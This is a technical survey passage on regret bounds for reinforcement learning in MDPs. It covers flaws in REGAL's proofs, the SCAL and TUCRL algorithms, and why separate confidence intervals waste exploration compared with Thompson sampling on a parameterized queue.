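This holds when the piece runs to its full length, because then $n=\ell$ and the bracket is zero. But a piece also ends when the agent has doubled its visits to some pair, and then $n$ can be smaller than $\ell$. Bartlett and Tewari replaced $n$ with $\ell$ in both terms. This gives a valid upper bound in the first term, but the minus sign reverses the inequality in the second, as Fruit and his coauthors noticed.

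The error is too large to ignore. If the guess is 1,024 and the piece ends after 256 steps, the bracket is $16b-8b=8b$. The proof bounds the chosen model's span only by $\mathrm{sp}^*+1/C$, which here is $\mathrm{sp}^*+32/b$. The leftover term can therefore be as large as $8b\,\mathrm{sp}^*+256$, but the agent can lose at most 256 in 256 steps.

Fruit and colleagues could not repair the proof, even by changing when episodes end. They conjecture that penalizing the span might not be enough to learn in MDPs with infinite diameter. The error leaves REGAL.D without a guarantee but does not show that the algorithm fails.

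### A lower bound that exceeds the possible regret

Bartlett and Tewari also claimed, as their Theorem 6, that regret must grow in proportion to the one-way diameter. According to the theorem, there is a constant $c_0$ such that, for every algorithm and every $d$, some MDP with one-way diameter at most $d$ causes regret of at least

$$c_0\,d\sqrt{SAT}\qquad\text{for all }T>SA.$$

This cannot be true as stated. When $T$ is just above $SA$, the square root is almost $T$, so the claimed regret exceeds $T$ for $d>1/c_0$. But no agent can lose more than 1 per step on average.

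Restricting the theorem to larger $T$ would remove this contradiction, but the proof has a deeper problem. It uses a hard MDP with a good state that gives reward 1 and a bad state that gives reward 0. Most actions in the good state lead to the bad state with probability $p$, while one better action leads there with probability $p-\varepsilon$. The agent needs $d$ steps on average to return from the bad state.

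Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the error as double counting. A wrong action can lose about $d$ units of future reward, because it can lead to about $d$ steps in the bad state. If the proof counts the whole loss at the action, it must not count any loss for the steps that follow. They read Bartlett and Tewari's sketch as counting the full loss again on every step.

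The sketch's arithmetic also fails. It requires on the order of $SAp/\varepsilon^2$ trials to find the better action, and later sets $p=1/d^2$ and $\varepsilon=p\sqrt{SA/T}$. Substituting these values gives on the order of $d^2T$ trials, which is more than the $T$ steps available when $d$ is large. Osband and Van Roy redid the argument with a consistent choice of $\varepsilon$ and obtained only $\sqrt{dSAT}$.

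Later upper bounds also rule out the claimed scaling for large $T$. The span is at most $d$ in the MDPs of Theorem 6, so EBF, which Zhang and Ji introduced in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019), can use $d$ as its bound on the span. Its regret is then of order $\sqrt{dSAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it grows only as $\sqrt d$. Osband and Van Roy had conjectured that some algorithm could match the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues, and EBF and PMEVI-DT later did.

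### SCAL, a version of REGAL.C that runs

REGAL.C's regret bound still stands, but Bartlett and Tewari gave no method for finding the best model under the limit. In *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018) suspect that a best model may not exist, because the best attainable average reward may depend on the starting state in some models that satisfy the limit.

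The SCAL algorithm limits the bias span of the policy instead of the model. It searches over pairs of a plausible model and a policy whose bias span in that model is at most $c$ and whose average reward is the same from every starting state. The best pair has an average reward at least as high as the optimal average reward in any well-behaved model that REGAL.C would accept, so the choice remains optimistic.

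SCAL finds the policy by running extended value iteration with values capped at $c$ above the lowest value. With $c=6$, the values 10, 5 and 0 become 6, 5 and 0. FOCUS later adopted this kind of cap.

Capping the values can keep the iteration from converging, or produce values that no policy attains. SCAL prevents both by slightly changing the confidence set so that every action has a tiny chance of leading to one fixed state and rewards can be as low as zero.

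SCAL's regret is of order $c\sqrt{\Gamma SAT}$ when $c$ is at least 1, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of next states that any state-action pair can lead to. Since $\Gamma$ is at most $S$, this never exceeds the order of REGAL.C's bound.

The bound requires $c$ to be at least the true span, and a lower value can permanently reduce the average reward. In one of Fruit and colleagues' examples, staying gives a reward of 0.5 in the first state and 1 in the second, and moving between the states gives none. The best policy moves to the second state and stays there, with an average reward of 1 and a span of 1. With $c=0.8$, the best permitted policy leaves the second state with probability 1/9, and its average reward is 0.8. When $c$ is too low, SCAL converges to the best policy within the limit, so here its average reward would stay 0.2 below the optimum.

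Fruit and colleagues tested SCAL on a three-state problem with one real decision, where a bad action reaches a poor state with probability 0.005. The diameter is about 200 and the span about 1. SCAL had lower regret than a version of UCRL2 with Bernstein intervals, and tighter limits on the span reduced its regret further. When they set the probability to zero, making the diameter infinite, UCRL2's regret grew in proportion to time, while SCAL soon found the optimal policy.

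### TUCRL and the price of logarithmic regret

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric proposed TUCRL in the paper that reports the sign error. The algorithm needs no bound on the span. It modifies UCRL2 by excluding transitions from a state-action pair to never-visited states once the agent has tried the pair more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 224 tries at step one million. The threshold rises with time, so the algorithm occasionally allows these transitions again, in case the states are reachable.

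Ignoring logarithms, the regret of TUCRL is of order

$$D_C\sqrt{\Gamma_C S_C AT}+D_C^2S^3A,$$

where the subscript $C$ restricts each quantity to the states that the agent can keep revisiting. The agent must begin in one of these states. TUCRL would not help in the start-and-home example, because the agent has already visited the state that it cannot return to. Its bound also still depends on a diameter, which can be much larger than the span.

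In the taxi simulation with 100 impossible states, UCRL2's regret grew in proportion to time, while TUCRL learned. With those states removed, the two performed similarly. SCAL did better than TUCRL because it had a bound on the span. Fruit and colleagues multiplied the confidence interval widths by 0.01 in these runs, so the theorems do not apply to the results.

They also proved that some learners must give up logarithmic regret. In their family of two-state MDPs, the agent can earn 0.5 per step where it is, or try to cross to a state where it can earn 1. Each attempt succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, and the agent gives up reward when one fails. If $\varepsilon=0$, an agent with logarithmic regret can make only about $\log T$ attempts in $T$ steps. But if $\varepsilon$ is positive and well below $1/\log T$, that many attempts will probably all fail, and the agent will earn 0.5 less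 than it could have on almost every step.

An algorithm with logarithmic regret at $\varepsilon=0$ can therefore keep losing reward at a constant rate for about $e^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps when $\varepsilon$ is positive. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is more than $10^{43}$ steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent. Fruit and colleagues argue that learning in a reasonable time is preferable to logarithmic regret. TUCRL learns in a reasonable time, and its regret grows as $\sqrt T$ in such MDPs. SCAL can have logarithmic regret because its limit $c$ rules out any $\varepsilon$ below $1/c$. The problem does not arise if the agent knows that the MDP is communicating, which excludes $\varepsilon=0$.

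*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) reports the same divide for bandits whose arms have hidden, changing states. Without a bound on the arms' bias spans, the regret of any algorithm that learns in all such problems must grow faster than $\log T$. The algorithm UCB-NOM uses an assumed bound that grows without limit, but its regret becomes logarithmic if it is given a true bound.

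### Doing without a known span

An agent cannot in general estimate the span first and then run REGAL.C or SCAL. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to find a tight upper bound on the span in every MDP. The proof uses two MDPs with optimal average rewards of 0.5 and $0.5+\varepsilon$. The span is 0.5 in one and can be 50 or more in the other. Telling them apart takes longer as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the difference in span remains. The diameter is easier to estimate, and Zamir and colleagues point to methods that do so to within a factor of two in a polynomial number of steps if the diameter is finite.

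Newer algorithms replace the estimate with a limit that grows with the length of the run, $T$. PMEVI-DT, by Boone and Zhang, assumes that the span is at most $T^{1/5}$, which holds for a span of 10 once $T$ reaches 100,000. FOCUS uses a limit that grows as $\sqrt T$ when the agent does not know the span. Both guarantees cover weakly communicating MDPs, including those with infinite diameter.

FOCUS even achieves the bound that Bartlett and Tewari claimed for REGAL.D, up to logarithms, if the span is at least 1. Once $T$ exceeds $(\mathrm{sp}^*)^2S^3A$, the guarantee for FOCUS applies and is smaller than the claimed bound. For shorter runs, regret is at most $T$, and

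$$T=\sqrt T\cdot\sqrt T\ \le\ \mathrm{sp}^*\sqrt{S^3A}\cdot\sqrt T\ =\ \mathrm{sp}^*S\sqrt{SAT}.$$

In 2018, Fruit and colleagues thought the flaw in REGAL.D might mean that no algorithm could replace the diameter with the span without prior knowledge.

The two MDPs in Zamir and colleagues' proof show why an agent still loses reward by not knowing the span. In both, the agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0.5 per step or try to leave, which gives no reward and succeeds with probability $1/B$. The second state gives a reward of 1. In one MDP the agent can remain there, and the span is $B$. In the other it immediately returns to the first state, and the span is 0.5. An agent that does not know the span must reach the second state to find out which MDP it is in. For $B=1{,}000$ it loses about 500 units of reward doing so. An agent that knows the span is 0.5 can avoid this loss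 by never trying to leave.

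## Why do separate confidence intervals waste exploration when a few parameters fix the whole model?

Gopalan and Mannor call it "potentially inefficient" for R-MAX, UCRL2 and REGAL to learn about every state-action pair separately in a parameterized MDP, but they do not prove that any of the three algorithms loses much reward by doing so.

### A queue with one unknown number

Their example is a queue that holds at most $M$ packets. The state is the number of packets in the queue. At each step a new packet arrives with probability $\theta$, and the agent chooses slow or fast service. If the queue is not empty, the chosen service removes one packet with probability $\mu$, which is higher for fast service. Each packet served adds to the agent's reward, while the service and each waiting packet subtract from it. The agent knows all of these numbers except $\theta$.

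When the queue is neither empty nor full, its length changes as follows:

- it falls by one with probability $\mu(1-\theta)$,
- it rises by one with probability $(1-\mu)\theta$,
- otherwise it stays the same, because a packet arrived and another left, or because neither happened.

With $\theta=0.5$ and service probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, this gives:

| Service | One packet fewer | Same length | One packet more |
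|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| fast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For $M=50$ there are 51 states and $2^{51}$ policies, but only one unknown, $\theta$. In a middle state, the expected change in length is $\theta-\mu$, so the agent can estimate $\theta$ by adding the known $\mu$ to the average change it has seen. Even if it has only used slow service on short queues, it can work out what fast service would do to a queue of 40.

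### 102 intervals for one number

UCRL2 cannot use the data this way. With 51 states and 2 actions, it has 102 pairs to learn about. At step one million, with $\delta=0.1$, its transition radius for a pair with $N$ visits is

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\cdot51\cdot\log(4\times10^7)}{N}}\ \approx\ \sqrt{\frac{12{,}500}{N}}.$$

The interval for a state-action pair excludes nothing until the pair has about 3,100 visits, because its radius is 2 or more before then. Visiting every pair that often would take almost 320,000 steps.

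Suppose instead that the agent sees arrivals and pools them. After 3,100 steps at any mix of queue lengths, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\theta$ to within about 0.022 at the same $\delta$. If the agent sees only the length of the queue, the margin is about 0.044 (away from the ends of the queue), because a change in length ranges from $-1$ to 1, twice the range of an arrival.

This comparison follows from UCRL2's formula and Hoeffding's inequality and is not in Gopalan and Mannor's paper. It is somewhat unfair to UCRL2, whose intervals have a much smaller error probability because they must hold for all pairs and at all steps. With an error probability that small, the margin for visible arrivals would be about 0.13. That still narrows down $\theta$ considerably, in the number of steps UCRL2 would need to get its first useful interval for a single pair.

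### Optimistic models that no arrival rate could produce

UCRL2 may also plan with a model that no value of $\theta$ can produce. The inner step from Jaksch and colleagues adds half the radius to the probability of the most valuable next state, even if the queue can't reach that state in one step because it changes by at most one packet at a time.

In Gopalan and Mannor's simulations, serving a packet gives a reward of 200 and holding one subtracts 1 per step. Waiting packets can therefore bring future reward, and a queue of 40 can be worth more than a queue of 3. Suppose that by step one million the agent has used slow service 100,000 times at length 3. The confidence radius for that state-action pair is still 0.35, so the optimistic model can include a jump from length 3 to length 40 with probability 0.18. That jump adds more than six packets per step on average, although at most one can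 arrive.

Telling the algorithm which transitions are possible would rule out such jumps, but the optimistic model could still have a different arrival rate in each state. For slow service, changing $\theta$ by $\delta$ moves the transition law by $1.4|\delta|$ in L1 distance. A radius of 0.35 therefore allows any arrival rate between 0.25 and 0.75 when the observed frequencies match $\theta=0.5$. The model can combine a rate of 0.75 at length 20 with a rate of 0.25 at length 21, or use different rates for slow and fast service at the same length.

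Some of the allowed laws do not match any arrival rate, even in a single state. If $u$ is the probability of one packet more and $d$ the probability of one packet fewer, then every value of $\theta$ gives

$$\frac{u}{1-\mu}+\frac{d}{\mu}\ =\ \theta+(1-\theta)\ =\ 1.$$

Raising $d$ from 0.15 to 0.25 under slow service, with $u$ unchanged, makes the sum 1.33. The confidence set can contain this law, but no queue with the known service probability follows it.

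An impossible model need not do much harm if the agent pools its data. *Reinforcement Learning and Regret Bounds for Admission Control* (Weber, Bušić and Zhu, 2024) studies a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects arriving jobs of $m$ classes. The algorithm estimates the arrival rates from all its data together, but its optimistic model may have a different mix of classes at each queue length, whereas the true mix is the same at every length. With finitely many servers, its regret is still at most of order $B\log T+\sqrt{mT\log T}$, where $B$ is the size of the buffer. This bound does not include the diameter, which grows exponentially with the buffer size when there are more places than servers.

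### The corner of the box

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) makes a related argument that applies even when state-action pairs share no parameters. If an algorithm has a separate interval for each quantity, the combinations it considers plausible form a box. UCRL2 plans as if the truth lay at the best corner of the box, where every quantity is at its most favourable limit at once. This is very unlikely when the quantities are independent. The combinations that are actually plausible form something closer to an ellipse, which leaves out the corners.

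If an algorithm raises each of 100 independent estimates by its standard deviation of 0.1, it raises their sum by 10. But the standard deviation of the sum is only $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$, because errors in different directions mostly cancel. In general, raising every estimate by one standard deviation exaggerates the uncertainty about a sum of $n$ such estimates by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

Osband and Van Roy illustrate this with an MDP that has only one action. In each episode the agent moves from a start state to one of many other states, all equally likely, and receives a reward that depends on where it lands. The average reward is easy to estimate, but in their simulations of 1,000 episodes, UCRL2's optimistic value moved further from the true value as they added states, even when they gave the algorithm the exact transition probabilities.

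A bad estimate can't reduce the agent's reward when there is only one action, but it can when there are two. Suppose there are 100 states, each giving a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second action that always gives 0.55. The agent knows the transition probabilities and the value of the second action, and adds one standard error to each state's average reward. After $n$ episodes, the optimistic value of the first action is too high by about $5/\sqrt n$, so the agent needs 10,000 episodes to see that the second action is better. By then it has lost 500 units of reward. If it instead added one standard error to the overall average, the value would be too high by about $0.5/\sqrt n$, and the agent would need 100 episodes and lose 5 units.

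The same thing happens over time when a plan uses an optimistic estimate at each of $H$ successive steps. The $H$ errors are all in the same direction, so they add up, whereas independent errors would partly cancel.

The box is an even worse description of the single-parameter queue, because one number determines all 102 transition laws. The plausible models form a short curve through the box, and almost every other model in it is impossible.

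The box does make planning easy, because extended value iteration can treat each pair separately. Osband and Van Roy point to results on linear bandits, whose mean rewards are linear in a few unknown numbers. There, finding the most optimistic point of an ellipse-shaped set can be NP-hard. Practical optimistic algorithms for that problem use boxes and lose a factor of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of unknowns. Osband and Van Roy suspected that, likewise, no optimistic algorithm for MDPs could be both practical and as data-efficient as Thompson sampling.

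For tabular MDPs, PMEVI-DT and FOCUS have since achieved the best possible worst-case rate with practical computation. But that rate allows for learning about every state-action pair separately, so an algorithm can achieve it and still waste exploration in the example with 100 coin flips.

### Does UCRL2 lose more in a queue?

None of this shows how much reward UCRL2 loses in a queue. Gopalan and Mannor compare UCRL2's logarithmic regret bound in their appendix with a bound for Thompson sampling that does not depend on the number of states. But UCRL2's actual regret in a queue may be far below its bound.

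The diameter can be very large because of states that the agent almost never visits. In the 51-state queue with $\theta=0.5$, packets arrive faster than slow service removes them, and an empty queue fills up in about 245 steps on average. With $\theta=0.2$, slow service removes packets faster than they arrive, and filling the queue takes about $10^{13}$ steps. UCRL2's main regret bound, which grows with the diameter, then exceeds $T$ for more than $10^{34}$ steps. Yet the agent has little reason to care about a full queue. Even if it always chooses slow service, it spends only about 14 steps in every million with more than 20 packets in the queue. Those queue lengths account for 60 of the 102 state-action pairs, so the agent could not visit each of them 3,100 times and would gain almost nothing if it did.

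Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi (2023) proved a formal version of this observation in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process*. In a birth-and-death process, the state can only rise or fall by one at a time, as in a queue. They study a processor whose queued jobs leave if they miss a deadline. The agent chooses the processor's speed and tries to keep both energy use and missed deadlines low. The diameter grows at least as fast as $S^{S-2}$ in the number of states $S$.

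They changed UCRL2 in two ways. Its confidence set contains only models with the same possible transitions as the true one, and its transition radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2At)}{N}},$$

without the factor $S$. The intervals remain separate, and Anselmi and colleagues note that the algorithm does not benefit from the small number of parameters that define the process. They proved that its expected regret is at most

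$$19\sqrt{E_2AT\log(2AT)}$$

plus a term that grows only as $T^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithms. The number $E_2$ depends on the rewards and on the ratio of the arrival rate to the rate at which waiting jobs reach their deadlines. When the two rates are equal, $\sqrt{E_2}$ is at most about 30 times the largest possible reward, whether the buffer holds ten jobs or ten million.

The proof improves on the general one in two places. One is the bound on the loss from an error in a transition law. In the general proof, this loss can be up to $D$, because the process might move to any state. Here the queue can only grow or shrink by one job, so the loss is at most the difference in value between neighbouring queue lengths, which grows only logarithmically with the length.

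The other improvement comes from how unevenly the agent visits the states. The general proof allows for equal visits to all $S$ states, in which case the square roots of the visit counts add up to $\sqrt{ST}$. If the agent instead spends half its time in the first state, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, the sum is at most

$$\sqrt T\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12}+\sqrt{\tfrac14}+\sqrt{\tfrac18}+\dots\right)\approx2.4\sqrt T,$$

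however many states there are. Anselmi and colleagues show that the visits really are this uneven by comparing every policy with the one that never runs the processor. Even then the queue stays mostly short, because jobs give up, and any other policy makes long queues rarer still.

So separate intervals do not always make regret grow with the number of states. But the theorem is much weaker for runs of realistic length, because the term that grows as $T^{1/4}$ has an enormous constant, as Anselmi and colleagues acknowledge. The constant contains the fourth power of the diameter. With ten states, two speeds and a diameter of $10^8$ (the value of $S^{S-2}$), the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for the first $10^{43}$ steps. Any waste from separate intervals would occur mainly at the start, where the theorem puts no useful limit on it.

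With the changes to the algorithm, the radius in the 51-state example falls below 2 after about 30 visits to a pair instead of 3,100. Most of that delay therefore comes from UCRL2 allowing for jumps to any of the 51 states. A tabular algorithm given the possible transitions can avoid this part of the delay, but it still has to narrow 102 intervals one by one.

The proof also does not carry over to every queue, because it needs long queues to be rare under every policy. In Gopalan and Mannor's queue, packets stay until they are served, so with $\theta=0.5$ an agent that keeps choosing slow service fills the queue. With $\theta=0.2$, long queues are rare under every policy, and a similar argument might work. Anselmi and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other problems, including admission control and routing.

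*Learning Optimal Admission Control in Partially Observable Queueing Networks* (2023) reports a bound of the same kind for admission control in whole networks of queues. Its main term does not contain the diameter or the number of states, but it does include a constant that depends on the network. This constant probably grows as the square root of the number of jobs allowed in the network, which would give regret of order $\sqrt{ST}$. A smaller term again contains $D^2$.

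### Exploration that no tabular learner can avoid

Proving that separate learning is wasteful requires a lower bound on regret. *Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning* (Ok, Proutiere and Tranos, 2018) gives one for ergodic MDPs, in which every policy eventually reaches every state. The bound is based on how much data a consistent algorithm needs to reject every confusing model, as is Boone and Maillard's later bound for communicating MDPs.

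Which models are confusing depends on what the agent knows in advance. If it knows only that the MDP is tabular, a confusing model can differ from the truth at a single pair. In the queue, for example, it might differ only in what fast service does at length 3, and make fast service the best choice there when it really is not. Data from other pairs cannot rule this out. Ok and colleagues prove that an optimal algorithm must therefore try each suboptimal pair about

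$$\frac{\log T}{K}$$

times, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at that pair between the true MDP and the hardest confusing model to reject. UCRL2 is consistent if $\delta$ shrinks suitably with $T$, so the lower bound applies to it even when the true environment is a simple queue.

An agent that knows it is facing the single-parameter queue has to consider only other values of $\theta$. Gopalan and Mannor show that in a middle state, each step distinguishes a value $\theta$ from the true value $\theta^*$ with a divergence of at least

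$$\tfrac12\,(\theta^*-\theta)^2\,(1+|2\mu-1|)^2,$$

whichever service the agent uses. The same holds at the ends of the queue with a different constant. No wrong value of $\theta$ can therefore agree with the truth on the pairs that the optimal policy visits, so there are no confusing models. In Ok and colleagues' bound, the constant in front of $\log T$ is then zero. A tabular learner has to keep returning to actions that look worse, while an agent that uses the structure can learn everything it needs by following the policy that looks best.

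Weaker knowledge can also help. Ok and colleagues consider MDPs in which similar states and actions have similar rewards and transition probabilities. If the agent knows how similar they are, the lower bound on regret need not grow with the number of states or actions. In preliminary experiments, an algorithm that used this knowledge had much lower regret than algorithms that did not.

The unavoidable waste may be much smaller than UCRL2's. If $K$ is 0.05 for some pair, the lower bound requires about 280 tries of it in a million steps, whereas UCRL2's interval excludes nothing until the pair has 3,100 visits. The lower bound also applies only to very long runs. With $\theta=0.2$ and slow service, the queue is full on about one step in a trillion, so the agent would need many trillions of steps to try the wrong action there a few dozen times.

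## Does Thompson sampling avoid the waste, and how strong is the evidence?

Thompson sampling, an idea from a 1933 paper by William Thompson, gives every candidate model a probability instead of ruling models in or out. Gopalan and Mannor call their version for parameterized MDPs TSMDP. The agent knows the rewards and starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameter $\theta$ that the user chooses. It then repeats three steps:

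1. Draw a value of $\theta$ from the current distribution.
2. Compute the policy with the highest average reward for that value.
3. Follow this policy until the process returns to the state in which the run began, and update the distribution after every transition.

The update is Bayes' rule. If action $a$ led from state $s$ to state $s'$, the new probability of each $\theta$ is

$$w_{t+1}(\theta)\ \propto\ p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,w_t(\theta),$$

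so every candidate gains or loses according to how well it predicted the transition. The updated distribution is called the posterior.

The random draw makes the agent explore. If a value of $\theta$ has a posterior probability of 10%, the agent follows the best policy for that value in about one episode out of ten, and less often as the data lower that probability.

### One transition on the queue

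Take the queue whose only unknown is the arrival rate $\theta$, with service probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each with prior probability 1/3. After a single transition at a middle length, the posterior probabilities are:

| What the agent sees | $\theta=0.2$ | $\theta=0.5$ | $\theta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| queue grows (slow or fast service) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
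| queue shrinks (slow or fast service) | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| same length, slow service | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| same length, fast service | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

A growing queue means a packet arrived, whether the agent used slow or fast service. An unchanged length suggests that nothing arrived if service was slow, but that one packet arrived and another left if service was fast.

If the queue grows from 3 to 4 under slow service, the expected arrival rate rises from 0.5 to 0.62. At length 40, the predicted chance of growth therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.43 for slow service and from 0.10 to 0.12 for fast service, although the agent has never seen a queue that long.

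The agent can't always act on this knowledge immediately, because it has to wait until it returns to the start state before it draws again. Suppose the true rate is 0.5, the run began with an empty queue, and the current policy uses slow service up to length 12 and fast service beyond. Half the episodes end after one step, because no packet arrives, but the others last about 217,000 steps on average. If the run had begun with 12 packets in the queue, episodes under the same policy would last about 3 steps on average.

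### How fast do wrong parameters lose their probability?

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two laws $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is the average amount by which one observation from $p$ raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of $p$ over $q$. Gopalan and Mannor average it over the states that a policy visits. Let $f_\pi(s)$ be the long-run fraction of steps that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ of the true MDP, and let $\theta^*$ be the true parameter. Then

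$$I_\pi(\theta)=\sum_s f_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid s,\pi(s))\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,\pi(s))\big)$$

measures how much evidence against $\theta$ the agent gathers per step while it follows $\pi$. If it has followed each policy for $V_\pi$ steps, the posterior is roughly

$$w(\theta)\ \propto\ w_0(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_\pi V_\pi\,I_\pi(\theta)\Big).$$

Once the exponent passes $\log T$, the probability of $\theta$ is about $1/T$, and the agent will draw it at most about once in the rest of the run. In a middle state of the queue with $\theta^*=0.5$, slow service gives a divergence of 0.143 for $\theta=0.2$ and 0.003 for $\theta=0.45$. In a run of a million steps, the agent needs about 100 steps to dismiss $\theta=0.2$ and about 4,700 to dismiss $\theta=0.45$.

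Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps on which the agent's action differs from the optimal policy's is at most

$$B+C\log T$$

for every $T$ above some $T_0$. The constant $B$ depends on $\delta$, the MDP and the prior, but not on $T$. The main assumptions are:

- The process keeps returning to the start state under every policy that the agent might choose.
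- All candidates allow the same transitions, and the ratios of their probabilities to the true ones are bounded.
- The prior gives enough probability to parameters near the truth.
- While the observed frequencies stay close to their expected values, the chance of drawing a parameter with the right policy stays above some positive number.

The proof divides the wrong parameters into two groups. Data from the optimal policy can reject the first group. The agent follows that policy in a constant fraction of episodes, so the probability of these parameters falls exponentially and they add only to $B$. The second group is the same as the truth, or almost the same, under the optimal policy. To reject these parameters, the agent has to follow worse policies until the exponent reaches about $\log T$. $C$ is the number of steps this takes in the least favourable order, divided by $\log T$.

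Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam had already achieved logarithmic regret in parameterized MDPs without Thompson sampling in 1989. They proved a lower bound with the same divergence and gave an algorithm that reaches it when the set of parameters is finite. Gopalan and Mannor contributed a method that also works for continuous sets.

### When one policy's data can reject many parameters

Theorem 5 shows how shared parameters reduce $C$. Suppose there are $m$ policies, and every wrong parameter in the second group has a divergence of at least $\Delta$ under its own best policy and under at least $L$ of the suboptimal policies. Then

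$$C\ \le\ \frac{m-L}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{2(1+a)(1+\varepsilon)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The number $a$ depends on the prior. It is 0 for a finite set of parameters and typically 1/2 per independent dimension for a continuous set. The theorem holds for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, but $T_0$ depends on $\varepsilon$.

Suppose there are 51 policies, one of them optimal, and $\Delta=0.05$. If each wrong parameter can be rejected only with data from its own policy, then $L=1$ and the first fraction is 1,000. If data from any policy can be used to reject it, then $L=50$ and the fraction is 20. Over a million steps, ignoring the second factor, this gives about 13,800 wrong actions in the first case and about 280 in the second.

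The queue is the second kind of problem. Whatever the agent does, the divergence per step is at least a constant times $(\theta^*-\theta)^2$. Let $\delta^*$ be the squared distance from $\theta^*$ to the nearest $\theta$ with a different best policy. Theorem 5 then gives at most on the order of

$$\frac{\log T}{\delta^*}$$

wrong actions, apart from $B$. Gopalan and Mannor contrast this with UCRL2's logarithmic bound, which contains $S^2$, and call it "a dramatic improvement".

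Their proof implies a stronger result for the queue than they state. Data from the optimal policy can rule out every wrong value of $\theta$, so the second group is empty and the $\log T$ term disappears. This agrees with the lower bound of Ok and colleagues, whose constant is zero here. With that term gone, however, the whole guarantee depends on $B$.

### What the constants hide

For a finite set of parameters, the proof doesn't rule out early data misleading the agent about every policy at once. It guarantees only that the posterior probability of the true parameter stays above its prior probability times $e^{-\lambda m}$, where $\lambda$ limits how far the data from one policy can mislead the agent. If the probability fell that low, the agent would need on the order of $e^{\lambda m}$ episodes to draw the true parameter. The proof's bound on $B$ therefore contains the term $m^2e^{\lambda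 m}$, which exceeds $10^{25}$ with $m=51$ policies and $\lambda=1$. The bound is probably very loose, because the proof adds up the worst luck for all policies, much as UCRL2 combines the most optimistic values from all its confidence intervals.

The starting point $T_0$ can be even larger. When the second group is not empty, the proof requires $\log T$ to exceed about $m/\Delta$. In the example with 51 policies and $\Delta=0.05$, the theorem applies only after more than $10^{440}$ steps.

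The bound's independence from the number of states also holds only if $\delta^*$ stays fixed as the queue gets longer. Gopalan and Mannor mention that the best policy may be a threshold rule, with slow service for short queues and fast service for long ones, and that the threshold may take all values from 0 to $M$ as $\theta$ varies. In that case about $M$ boundaries divide the range of $\theta$ into intervals with an average length of at most about $1/M$. A true rate in an interval of that length is within $1/(2M)$ of a boundary, so $\delta^*$ is at most $1/(4M^2)$. The bound is then at least $4M^2\log T$, which grows with the square of the queue's capacity, just as UCRL2's bound grows with $S^2$. For $M=50$ and a million steps, that is at least about 138,000 wrong actions.

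This is less serious than it sounds, because neighbouring thresholds differ in only one state, so confusing them loses little reward. Theorem 1 bounds the number of wrong actions, regardless of how much reward each one loses, whereas UCRL2's bound is on lost reward, and both are only upper limits.

Gopalan and Mannor also bound ordinary regret (Theorem 2). This bound grows as $\sqrt T$, up to a very slowly growing factor. The $\sqrt T$ comes from random variation in the rewards while the agent follows the optimal policy, so an agent that knew the MDP from the start would have the same term. The part of the bound due to learning is again $B+C\log T$, times a constant.

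They did not verify all the assumptions for the queue. They write that the assumptions "can be shown" to hold with the techniques they used for another example, a two-state MDP with four unknown transition probabilities. That example is tabular, with no parameters shared between state-action pairs.

### The queue simulation

Gopalan and Mannor also compared TSMDP and UCRL2 on a queue with room for 50 packets. Serving a packet earns 200, each waiting packet costs 1 per step, and fast service costs 25 per step. The arrival rate depends on the length of the queue through a bell curve,

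$$0.95\,\exp\left(-\frac{(s-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

whose centre $c$ and width $\sigma$ are unknown to the agent. The true values are 0.6 and 0.3 times the number of states, or about 31 and 15. Packets therefore arrive at an empty queue with probability 0.13, and at a queue of 31 with probability 0.95.

A wrong policy can earn far less than the best one, which earns 96.4 per step. By a rough calculation, an agent that starts with an empty queue and always uses fast service earns about 1 per step, because the queue never gets long enough to attract many packets. Always using slow service earns about 11, because the queue fills up. Using slow service up to about 22 packets and fast service beyond that earns about 95.

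TSMDP started with a uniform prior on a grid of 19 centres and 10 widths. Gopalan and Mannor ran UCRL2 with $\delta$ set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and $1/T$. They simulated runs of 10 to a million steps, with 1,000 runs of each length, and plotted the average regret and the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. In longer runs, Thompson sampling had clearly lower regret than UCRL2.

The result shows that using the shared structure can help a great deal, but it does not isolate the effect of sampling. TSMDP only had to choose among 190 curves, while UCRL2 did not use the curve structure and had to learn about each state-action pair separately. Gopalan and Mannor say only that the advantage is "presumably" due to the structure. They could have tested this by running an optimistic agent with the same 190 candidates, or Thompson sampling with a separate prior for every state-action pair, but they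 ran neither. Nor did they run certainty equivalence on the grid, which might also do well when almost every transition helps to identify the curve.

All 1,000 runs also use the same true curve, so they show how much luck matters in this queue but not how the two methods compare across queues.

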